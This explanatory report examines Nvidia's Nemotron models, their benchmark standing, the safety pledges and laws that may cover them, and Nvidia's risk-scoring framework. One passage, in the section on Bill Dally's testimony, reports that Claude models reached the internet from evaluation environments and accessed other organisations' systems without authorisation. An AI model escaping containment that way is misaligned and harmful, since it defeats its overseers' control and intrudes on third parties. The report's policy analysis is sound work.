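# Nvidia's AI safety commitments, trustworthy-AI policies and model documentation

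## Nvidia as a model developer and the safety practices it is measured against

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most developers of advanced AI train and run their models. Many of its customers, including OpenAI, keep their models closed, which means outsiders can send requests to the developer's servers but can't get a copy of the model. Nvidia also develops its own models and gives them away. TradingPedia's *Nvidia Expands Open-Source AI Lineup With Next-Generation Nemotron Models* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, lists models for physics simulation and autonomous driving as well as ordinary language models.

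Nvidia's models are open-weight. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* defines open-weight models as ones whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and customise, for example by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of their choosing. The main families are Nemotron and Cosmos. Nemotron is a line of language models for AI agents, programs that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Cosmos belongs to what Nvidia calls physical AI, models that simulate or control physical things such as robots and vehicles.

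OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or beyond the most capable level of their time) have begun to publish rules for handling dangerous capabilities, test for those capabilities before release and let outsiders test too. Nvidia has signed public pledges along these lines and published its own framework. It is harder to tell how far Nvidia applies these safety practices to Nemotron and Cosmos, partly because its models trail the best ones and partly because some of the practices assume that the developer keeps control of the weights.

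### The Nemotron releases

NVIDIA (2025) announced the Nemotron 3 family in three sizes on 15 December 2025 and released the smallest, Nano, that day. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). The sizes below therefore include both the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory a model needs, and the number of active parameters, which determines how much computing each token takes.

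| Date | Model | Parameters (active per token) | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion (3 billion) | Small, targeted tasks |
| 11 March 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | General-purpose agents |
| 4 June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | Hard reasoning, complex agents |
| 11 August 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion (3 billion) | Large volumes of routine requests |
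| 15 October 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion (12 billion) | Agents that handle images, documents and video |
| October 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion (9 billion) | Personal computers |
| Early 2027 (planned) | Nemotron 4 Super | – | Coding and office work |

Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、AIモデル「Nemotron 3.5」シリーズを拡充* (2026) notes that Nemotron 3 came in different sizes, while the 3.5 models come in versions for particular uses. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard*, presented Lightning as a model for specialised tasks inside larger systems of agents. Nvidia made Super VL by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Ultra model. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the family also has separate lines for documents, retrieval, speech and safety. The safety line supplies guardrails, which are checks outside a model that block or change its inputs, outputs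 or actions.

Nvidia is unusually open about how it makes these models. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that the company published training data, training recipes and reinforcement learning environments for Ultra under a licence that permits commercial use. These materials help anyone who wants to rebuild or adapt the model, but a developer can publish them while disclosing little about what the model could do if misused.

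On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4, with the Super version to be released first. Its advertised strengths include "frontier accuracy for agentic tasks". *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, published by Tom's Hardware, notes that nobody can check such claims until the model is released.

### How capable the models are

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on open and closed models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Version 5.0 uses nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Raschka, 2026). The scores below date from November 2026. The leader's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the other closed models' scores from Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze*, and the open models' scores from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* and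 *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Closed | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi | Open | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z AI | Open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | Open | 31 |
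| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Open | 14 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Open | 12 |

Ultra scores 12, while the median for open-weight models in its size class is 23. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 with about a twentieth of Ultra's parameters. Nvidia's models are faster, however. Ultra takes an average of 4.3 minutes per task in the index, while comparable models take 14.

Ultra looked much stronger when it was released. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) scored it 47.7 and ranked it the most intelligent American open-weight model, behind the Chinese Kimi K2.6 at 53.9. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* put the best closed model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, at 61. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests, so Ultra's drop from 47.7 to 12 does not mean that the model got worse. Raschka warns that scores from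 different versions reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. But Ultra did fall in rank, because by November at least two other American companies, Thinking Machines and Reflection, had open models ahead of both Nemotrons.

### The practices expected of a frontier developer

In 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a published safety policy for the most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025, including Nvidia's. These policies and what leading laboratories now do when they release a model provide a short checklist.

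1. A framework with thresholds. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. A threshold in it is a stated level of ability at which further precautions become compulsory. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, is meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known threat.
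2. Dangerous-capability evaluations before release. These test whether a model can materially help with severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or act autonomously in dangerous ways. They need elicitation, which means that the testers work to bring out everything the model can do. A content-safety evaluation is a different exercise: it checks whether the model refuses harmful requests and avoids harmful text, and a model can pass it while remaining perfectly able to do the harm.
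3. Outside testers. People independent of the developer examine the model before the public gets it. Some of this work is red teaming, deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave so that the developer can fix the weakness.
4. Protection of the weights. The developer guards them against theft, since a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.
5. A published system card. This is a detailed report on what the developer tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. A model card is the shorter relative, a summary of a model's uses, data, performance and limits.
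6. Incident reporting. The developer tells the authorities, and preferably the public, when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 illustrates the third item and, in part, how safeguards work. The two names refer to one underlying model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the AI Security Institute (a British government body), METR and Frontier Design tested it before release. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse, and organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for it. All of this comes from Anthropic's own account of the release, which is weaker evidence than the testers' reports would be.

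METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. Six companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Nvidia has five: security for the weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting development, accountability and a procedure for updates. The Korean company Naver also has five, and only Cohere has fewer. Nvidia's framework lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, a commitment to full elicitation and a timetable for evaluations. Most of these gaps concern finding out what a model can do and deciding in advance how to respond. Without a threshold, even an alarming test result does not automatically trigger a response. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so its table does not show how well any company carries one out.

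Developers set their thresholds by what a model can do, so a checklist for frontier models can still be relevant to Nemotron, even though it scores only 12 or 14 on the Intelligence Index and the leader scores 65. METR quotes OpenAI's finding, on record by 2025, that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The leading models have improved a lot since then, and a model that trails them in late 2026 may well have caught up with the systems that worried their developers in 2025. Finding out whether Ultra has done so would take dangerous-capability evaluations, because none of the Intelligence Index's nine tests measures help with weapons.

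### Open weights and a chipmaker's incentives

The developer of a closed model can revise its safeguards after release. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that when a request to the earlier Fable 5.1 triggered a safety flag, Anthropic's servers passed it to a different Claude model, and that this fallback produced about 4% of the output during the index tests. If someone bypasses the screening, Anthropic can repair it, close the account or withdraw the model.

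Nvidia can do none of this once it has released a Nemotron model. Its own compressed version of Bolt, for example, fits into 24 gigabytes of memory, which a gaming PC can have. Another company, Unsloth, distributes converted copies on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and its *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* includes a one-line command for running the model at home. If Nvidia deleted its own page, Unsloth's copy and every copy on a private disk would remain. Nvidia also cannot monitor people who run the model locally, because their requests never reach it. These users can leave out guardrails, which are separate programs. Their own fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals that the developer trained into the weights during post-training (the further training that shapes a finished base model's behaviour).

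Anthropic could offer one model in a guarded form to the public and a less guarded form to organisations it had vetted. An open-weight developer in effect gives the less guarded form to everyone. This changes how much each item on the checklist matters. Protecting the weights from theft matters only until release. Testing before release matters more, because the developer cannot recall the model if it later discovers a problem, and the tests should cover the model as a determined user would alter it, with the refusals trained away. Nvidia's framework sets no conditions for halting deployment, which is awkward for the same reason, although a model whose development Nvidia halts presumably never ships either.

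In Nvidia's defense, another Nemotron seems to add little danger for now, because anyone looking for an open model to misuse can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores more than three times as high on the index as Nvidia's best model. This assumes that the index is a reasonable guide to dangerous capabilities, and the argument will no longer hold if Nvidia catches up, as it is trying to do with Nemotron 4. Nvidia also argues that openness invites scrutiny. TradingPedia reports that the company publishes data and tools so that governments and businesses can evaluate the models' security for themselves. This is a real advantage over closed models, but their findings come too late for Nvidia to withhold the weights.

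Nvidia's business also differs from a laboratory's. Nvidia makes its money from GPUs and does not need to profit from its models, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 3 open models to enable multi-agent systems* (2025). Wide use of open models helps it sell chips. A laboratory that sells access to a model has to deal with misuse on its own service, while Nvidia is exposed more through its customers and through Washington. Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that open models have drawn scrutiny from lawmakers and regulators there.

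### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A pledge is evidence of what a company intended, or wanted to appear to intend, when it signed, while a model card contains what the company chose to disclose. If a card has no results for a dangerous-capability evaluation, readers can't tell from the card alone whether nobody ran the evaluation or Nvidia withheld the results. Even plain facts in a card may need checking. In the card for Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) dates the model's development from December 2025 to April 2026 but puts the cutoff of its post-training data in May.

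Along with Nemotron 4, Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a suite that Tom's Hardware describes as covering sycophancy, code security and harmful behaviour. Like any published tool, the suite is evidence of what is available to use, but it doesn't establish that Nvidia ran it on its own models before releasing them, or that a bad result would have delayed a release. Product certification is stronger evidence because an outside body has checked the product against a written standard, but it applies only to that product and what the standard covers.

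Outside tests measure the models most directly, but each covers a particular version under particular conditions, and some testers work with the company they are testing. Artificial Analysis, for example, evaluated Ultra before its release in partnership with Nvidia. Company scores, such as METR's count of elements, mostly measure what companies' documents say. A company may test its models carefully despite having a thin framework, or fail to follow a framework that contains all nine elements.

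## The public pledges Nvidia has signed and the laws that apply to it

Nvidia has signed three voluntary public pledges on AI safety: a set of White House commitments in 2023, the Seoul commitments by early 2025 and a White House accord in September 2026. They differ considerably in which models they cover. For Nemotron, this coverage matters at least as much as the promises themselves, because a pledge about frontier models may not apply to models that trail the leaders as far as Nvidia's do.

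### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration obtained the first commitments in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On 12 September the White House announced a second round with eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The table lists the eight commitments from the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version the second group joined, and suggests what an outsider could check for each.

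| Commitment | What the company promises | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Testing by its own staff and independent experts for major releases, with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, tool use, self-replication and bias | A public account of its procedures, which the company also promises |
| Information sharing | To set up or join a forum on frontier safety standards and exchange information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Membership of a forum, though the exchanges may stay private |
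| Security of weights | To give only staff who need it access to unreleased weights, and to run a programme against insider threats | Very little, unless the company describes its practices |
| Outside reports of flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour | The terms of the bounty programme |
| Marking of AI content | Watermarks or provenance data for AI-generated audio and images, and a tool that detects them | The outputs and the tool |
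| Public reporting | A report on each significant new release, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and adversarial tests | The reports |
| Research on societal risks | Work on bias, privacy, child protection and AI safety | Publications, though almost any research would count |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support for AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and for education | Projects, with the same difficulty |

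The pledges on red teaming and public reporting apply most directly to how Nvidia tests Nemotron. Nvidia's report on a model should include the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons, as far as it can responsibly publish them. Companies have some leeway, because they need only give attention to each risk "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

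The White House announcement describes the commitment on weights as an agreement to release them only intentionally and after considering the security risks. For Nvidia, which gives its weights away, this in practice means considering misuse before it uploads a model. An outsider would need some record of Nvidia having done so to know whether it happened.

The White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies that made voluntary commitments or to tell the public what they had done, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues. The paper also finds the wording often too vague to show what would satisfy a commitment. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would be an obvious choice of forum for sharing information, and Nvidia is not among the six members the paper lists. But the information-sharing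 commitment allows other forums too, so this doesn't establish that Nvidia broke it.

### Which Nemotron models the 2023 commitments cover

The White House changed the scope of the commitments between the two rounds. In July, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", giving GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September text instead compares a new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

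This makes a large difference to Nvidia. If the industry frontier moves as other companies release better models, the July wording would have excluded even Nemotron 3 Ultra, which trailed the leading models at release. The September wording covers any Nemotron that beats all of Nvidia's earlier models. That almost certainly includes Ultra, and probably Nemotron 3.5 Super VL too, since it scores slightly higher than Ultra on the current Intelligence Index. It probably doesn't include the much smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

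"Current" could also mean current in September 2023, in which case nearly every recent Nemotron model, including Lightning, is in scope. "Overall more powerful" is also unclear, because a video model such as Cosmos is hard to rank against a language model, and the September clause dropped the separate standard that the July clause had for image generators.

The clause limits only the commitments that mention particular models, which cover red teaming, model weights, reports of flaws, content marking and public reporting. The promises to share information, study societal risks and work on society's greatest challenges apply to Nvidia as a company, whatever it releases.

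President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody rescinded the voluntary commitments. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. It's not obvious whose regulations would count, so Nvidia could argue that the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 has already ended its commitments. The California law probably doesn't apply to any of Nvidia's models, so Nemotron would then be covered by neither the commitments nor that law. There is no sign that Nvidia has taken this position, but the text of the commitments doesn't rule it out.

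### Bill Dally's testimony

On the day Nvidia joined, its chief scientist testified before a Senate subcommittee that was considering AI legislation. Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally*, called the commitments "a solid start" and said Nvidia already had internal guidance on managing the risks of AI models. He wanted licensing to depend on how AI is used, so that AI services in high-risk fields such as medicine and banking would need a licence, while less risky applications could have lighter rules.

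Dally treated frontier models separately, defining them as next-generation models that "vastly exceed the capabilities of anything we have today", which excluded the ChatGPT, Bard, Ernie and Llama of the time. He said such models might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, so developers should not release them before they are safe and reliable. Taken literally, this definition can never apply to a model that is already out, because "we have" that model "today". The scope clause that Nvidia accepted the same day is much broader, covering the next model that surpasses Nvidia's own best even if competitors have better ones.

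NVIDIA also says in its account of the hearing that Dally suggested a role for regulators in making sure that exceptionally large new models are accurate and safe. His written testimony is vaguer on this point. In it, he encourages policymakers to work with industry on concerns about frontier models.

He called the fear that AI might escape human control "science fiction". He argued that a model can do only what people train it to do and can affect only what they connect its outputs to, so people will always decide how much power it has. That argument is less reassuring for an agent than it was for a chatbot in 2023. Nvidia builds Nemotron models to use tools, and once the weights are public, whoever runs a model chooses what to connect it to. Developers also sometimes fail to contain their own models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes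 that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nvidia was not among the sixteen companies that had agreed to them. On 7 February 2025 the British government added more organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. Signatories were due to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which began in Paris on 10 February.

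Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company must publish a framework for severe risks, with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which is a stronger pledge than any in the White House commitments.

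Nvidia published its Frontier AI Risk Assessment as its framework under the Seoul pledge. METR found no capability thresholds in it, but that alone doesn't put Nvidia in breach. The pledge lets a company base its thresholds on estimates of risk, on safeguards or on the setting in which people use the model, provided it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. METR also found that the framework has no conditions for halting deployment. This is harder to reconcile with the pledge, which covers deployment as well as development.

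The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". No Nemotron model comes close on current scores, so the promise not to deploy a dangerous model doesn't, by its own terms, restrain any Nemotron release so far. Nvidia probably expected the pledge to cover some of its models eventually, since it would otherwise have had little reason to sign, and Nemotron 4 may yet meet the definition.

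The signatories also affirmed a list of best practices, including red teaming and public reporting, that repeats the eight White House commitments almost word for word. Like the rest of the pledge, the list applies only to frontier models, so it covers fewer of Nvidia's models than the older White House commitments do.

No regulator verifies that companies keep the pledge, but the part about documents is fairly easy to check because anyone can read a framework. The companies also promised to be open about how they implement their frameworks and to explain the role of governments, academics and other outsiders in assessing their models. They may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public but should still share it with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

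### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. Chief executive Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several executives who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of AMD, which also designs AI chips. Chip companies evidently did not have to sign, but Nvidia joined five developers of frontier models in doing so.

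As Mascellino describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees to it that the company fixes any problems.
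3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord goes further than the earlier pledges by having an auditor examine whether the company's whole system of controls is working. The 2023 commitments involve outside experts in testing models. The auditor's reports go to the board and the public may never see them, so an outsider can check little more than whether a company has named an auditor and a committee.

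The Accord is not legally enforceable, and Trump has called it "morally binding". Its wording is still fairly firm. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories as committing to the controls and audits whether or not any law requires them. The signatories have not settled what an audit must cover. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Nvidia could therefore choose a lenient auditor and a narrow set of questions without breaking the Accord.

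On 17 November, Nvidia's board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee to oversee where the company's technology goes. *Nvidia’s board sets up an export control committee after Huang’s exit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington had been pressing the board about chips reaching China, and that the committee was set up five days after Huang resigned as chief executive. In early December, Tom's Hardware wrote of his reinstatement. Nvidia's announcement of the committee mentions neither the Accord nor the safety of Nvidia's own models.

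The committee does show that Nvidia can build the kind of structure the Accord describes. It has three directors and meets at least quarterly, two internal teams report to it directly, and it will bring in independent experts. Nvidia could give it responsibility for Nemotron or set up a second committee like it. Instead, Nvidia followed the committee on 30 November with an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes. Model Risk Bench, announced the next day, is closer to the subject of the Accord, but it is a suite of tests and cannot replace an auditor. As of early December, Nvidia does not seem to have publicly named an external auditor for its models or a board committee to oversee them. Only two months had passed, though, and it could have been negotiating with an auditor in private.

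### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act is binding on any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. If Nvidia's licences qualify, ordinary Nemotron models need only the copyright policy and the data summary, neither of which concerns dangerous capabilities.

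The Act imposes much stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk when a model's training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), and the Commission can also designate a model that took less. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-source models are not exempt. These duties closely resemble the checklist for a frontier developer. The Commission can fine a provider that neglects them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

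A company can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary and says signing it can reduce paperwork and legal uncertainty. The Code's safety and security chapter contains practices for models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

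Nvidia does not appear to have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as American signatories, says that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and describes Meta as the most notable company to have refused as of January 2026. This is weak evidence, because the article lists prominent companies and Nvidia could have signed since. The Commission keeps the definitive list and adds names as it confirms them. A company that hasn't signed still has to obey the AI Act, but must demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

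### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million (Nvidia's is far higher) must also publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Before deploying a new frontier model, these large developers must assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary of the results, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The attorney general can seek penalties from them of up to $1 million per violation.

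If SB 53 applied to Nvidia, the company's Frontier AI Risk Assessment would no longer be purely voluntary, and Nvidia would break the law by ignoring its own framework. But the law's revenue test matters only for a company that has crossed the compute threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's definitions, so Nvidia's position should be much the same in both states. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Whether it covers Nvidia depends on its definitions, which may differ from California's.

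### Does Nemotron 3 Ultra cross the compute lines?

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. About two of the six run the token through the model, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), puts Ultra's active parameters at 55 billion. Suppose that Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration. Then:

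6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10^24 operations

This is two-thirds of the EU threshold and about a fifteenth of California's. Counting all 550 billion of Ultra's parameters, instead of only the active ones, would wrongly give 6.6 × 10^25, which is far above the EU threshold.

The conclusion about California holds even if the assumed token count is well off, since Ultra would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The EU threshold is much closer, at about 30 trillion tokens.

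The estimate also leaves out several things, and most of them would raise the total. It ignores part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and this work grows when a model trains on long documents. Nvidia also trained Ultra to predict several tokens ahead, with extra layers that may add to the count. (It used a compact number format called NVFP4 for pretraining, which makes each operation cheaper but does not reduce the number of operations.)

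Post-training is probably the largest omission. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. At that rate, Ultra would have to generate and learn from nearly 8 trillion tokens to get from 6.6 × 10^24 operations to 10^25, which is a lot for post-training alone. But under the Commission's guidelines, computing used to generate synthetic training data can also count, and that could close some of the gap. Ultra is probably below the EU line, but Nvidia would have to publish its own count to settle it. If the total did exceed 10^25, Nvidia would have to notify the Commission.

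Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Super VL, which Nvidia distilled from Ultra, scores slightly higher than Ultra with about a fifth of the active parameters. If a law's coverage depends on the number of operations, it can exclude a small model distilled from a larger one.

Nvidia's next models may also cross these thresholds. Tom's Hardware reports that a Nemotron 4 Ultra will follow Nemotron 4 Super. Even if it had no more active parameters than the current Ultra, training it on 50% more data than assumed here would bring it to the EU threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is much further off, but SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that will exceed that threshold, so the law could apply to Nvidia months before it released the model.

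## How Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment scores and governs risk

No law yet seems to require Nvidia to have a frontier safety framework, so it could design its own largely as it liked. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for grading Nvidia's AI products, from shop cameras to language models, and explains how the company would apply it to a frontier model. The current version applies from August 2025. An earlier one was public by March of that year, when METR included it in a comparison of twelve policies.

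Nvidia assesses a product's risk in two stages. In the preliminary risk assessment, during design, it puts the product into a broad risk category. In the detailed risk assessment, its engineers look for particular hazards, score each one, add safeguards and score it again.

### The preliminary assessment

Nvidia rates each product from 1 to 5 on where people will use it, what it can do and how autonomously it acts. The table gives the attributes that Simkin and colleagues list for each level, though they say the list is not exhaustive.

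| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, translation | Model that only answers requests |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent (same input, same actions) |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transportation, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
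| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| MR5 | – | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval |

A product's model risk (MR) score is the highest of the three ratings. For example, a program that recognises objects in images is MR1 if it counts stock in a shop under supervision, because it scores 1 on all three. If a hospital uses the same program to spot surgical instruments, it is MR3 because healthcare scores 3. If a shop uses it to monitor the entrance and lets it act without anyone's approval, it is MR5 because its autonomy scores 5. Simkin and colleagues also rate frontier models MR5.

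Taking the highest rating is cautious in one way, because a low rating on one criterion can't cancel a high one on another. But several high ratings count no more than one, so a model rated 4 on all three criteria gets the same MR4 as a text generator that a defence ministry uses only to draft letters.

The lowest level of intended use includes "no intended industry", which is odd because a general-purpose model that anyone can download has no intended industry, yet people can use it in any industry, including defence. The intended-use criterion doesn't help Nvidia assess the risk of such a model, so the assessment depends entirely on the other two criteria.

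### Who has to approve a product

At MR1 and MR2, the engineering team only has to document its test results. At MR3, it also documents its safeguards, and there are periodic reviews. MR4 and MR5 products need a detailed risk assessment. The business unit's leader must approve an MR4 product, while an independent committee must approve an MR5 product. Simkin and colleagues give Nvidia's AI ethics committee as an example of such a committee. It belongs to the company, so "independent" must mean independent of the product team. They don't say who sits on the committee or when it has to refuse approval.

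The step from MR4 to MR5 matters most because oversight moves from a business unit leader, who presumably wants the unit's products to ship, to an ethics committee, which has no sales target.

Molecule discovery is an MR3 capability, so a model that designs molecules for a drug company needs nobody's approval under the published rules unless its autonomy raises its score to MR4. Nvidia's framework also lists chemical and biological weapons among its frontier hazards. According to METR, the Emirati company G42 says in its own framework that developing ways to evaluate and mitigate the risks of biological design tools is critical.

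If Nvidia reassesses a product and the score rises, the stricter rules apply before the new version ships. For example, a transport model that Nvidia repurposes for defence goes from MR3 to MR4 and then needs the business-unit leader's approval.

Ordinary safeguards don't lower the score. The perception software of an automated vehicle stays at MR3 even if it never makes a mistake. Nvidia can lower a score only by restricting the product's intended use. For example, an MR5 model becomes MR4 if engineers test it under defined conditions and then use technical means to confine it to those conditions. This works for a model inside a machine or on Nvidia's servers, but not for downloadable weights, because whoever runs them can remove the restriction. An open-weight model that starts at MR5 should therefore keep that score.

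### The detailed assessment

The detailed assessment has five parts: specifying the use, identifying hazards, analysing the risks, mitigating them and evaluating the remaining risk. Nvidia fits these into a V-model, an engineering scheme in which every stage of design has a matching stage of testing. Engineers break the requirements down into parts on the left side of the V, then check each part and finally the whole on the right. They repeat this cycle several times as the product matures, and they redo the risk assessment if, for instance, someone changes a major component or a severe hazard occurs.

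The specification of use includes the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the product should work and the people it will affect. For an image model, these conditions include what the surroundings look like. Engineers can then build a test set that covers the domain, and any relevant condition they cannot measure counts as a known limitation. Simkin and colleagues accept that this is hard for frontier models, whose domain is open-ended.

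The assessment's scope depends on the kind of product. For a complete system, such as a robot, engineers can add safeguards to the system, the model and the training data. Nvidia doesn't count a file of weights as a system, because somebody else has to build the rest, so the assessment covers only the model and its data. Models that Nvidia hosts on its website for people to try get a hybrid treatment, with limits on the number of requests and restrictions on inputs and outputs. Simkin and colleagues say there are fewer ways to reduce a model's risk once people can download it.

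### The hazard formula

Engineers score each hazard by multiplying its likelihood, severity and observability:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | High 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual 0.5 |
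| Detectability | Latent fault 2, hard to detect 1, easy to detect 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localised 0.5 |

Higher is always worse, so a hazard that is hard to observe gets a high score for observability. The worst possible hazard is frequent, permanent, instantaneous, latent and random:

4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64

The mildest gets 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

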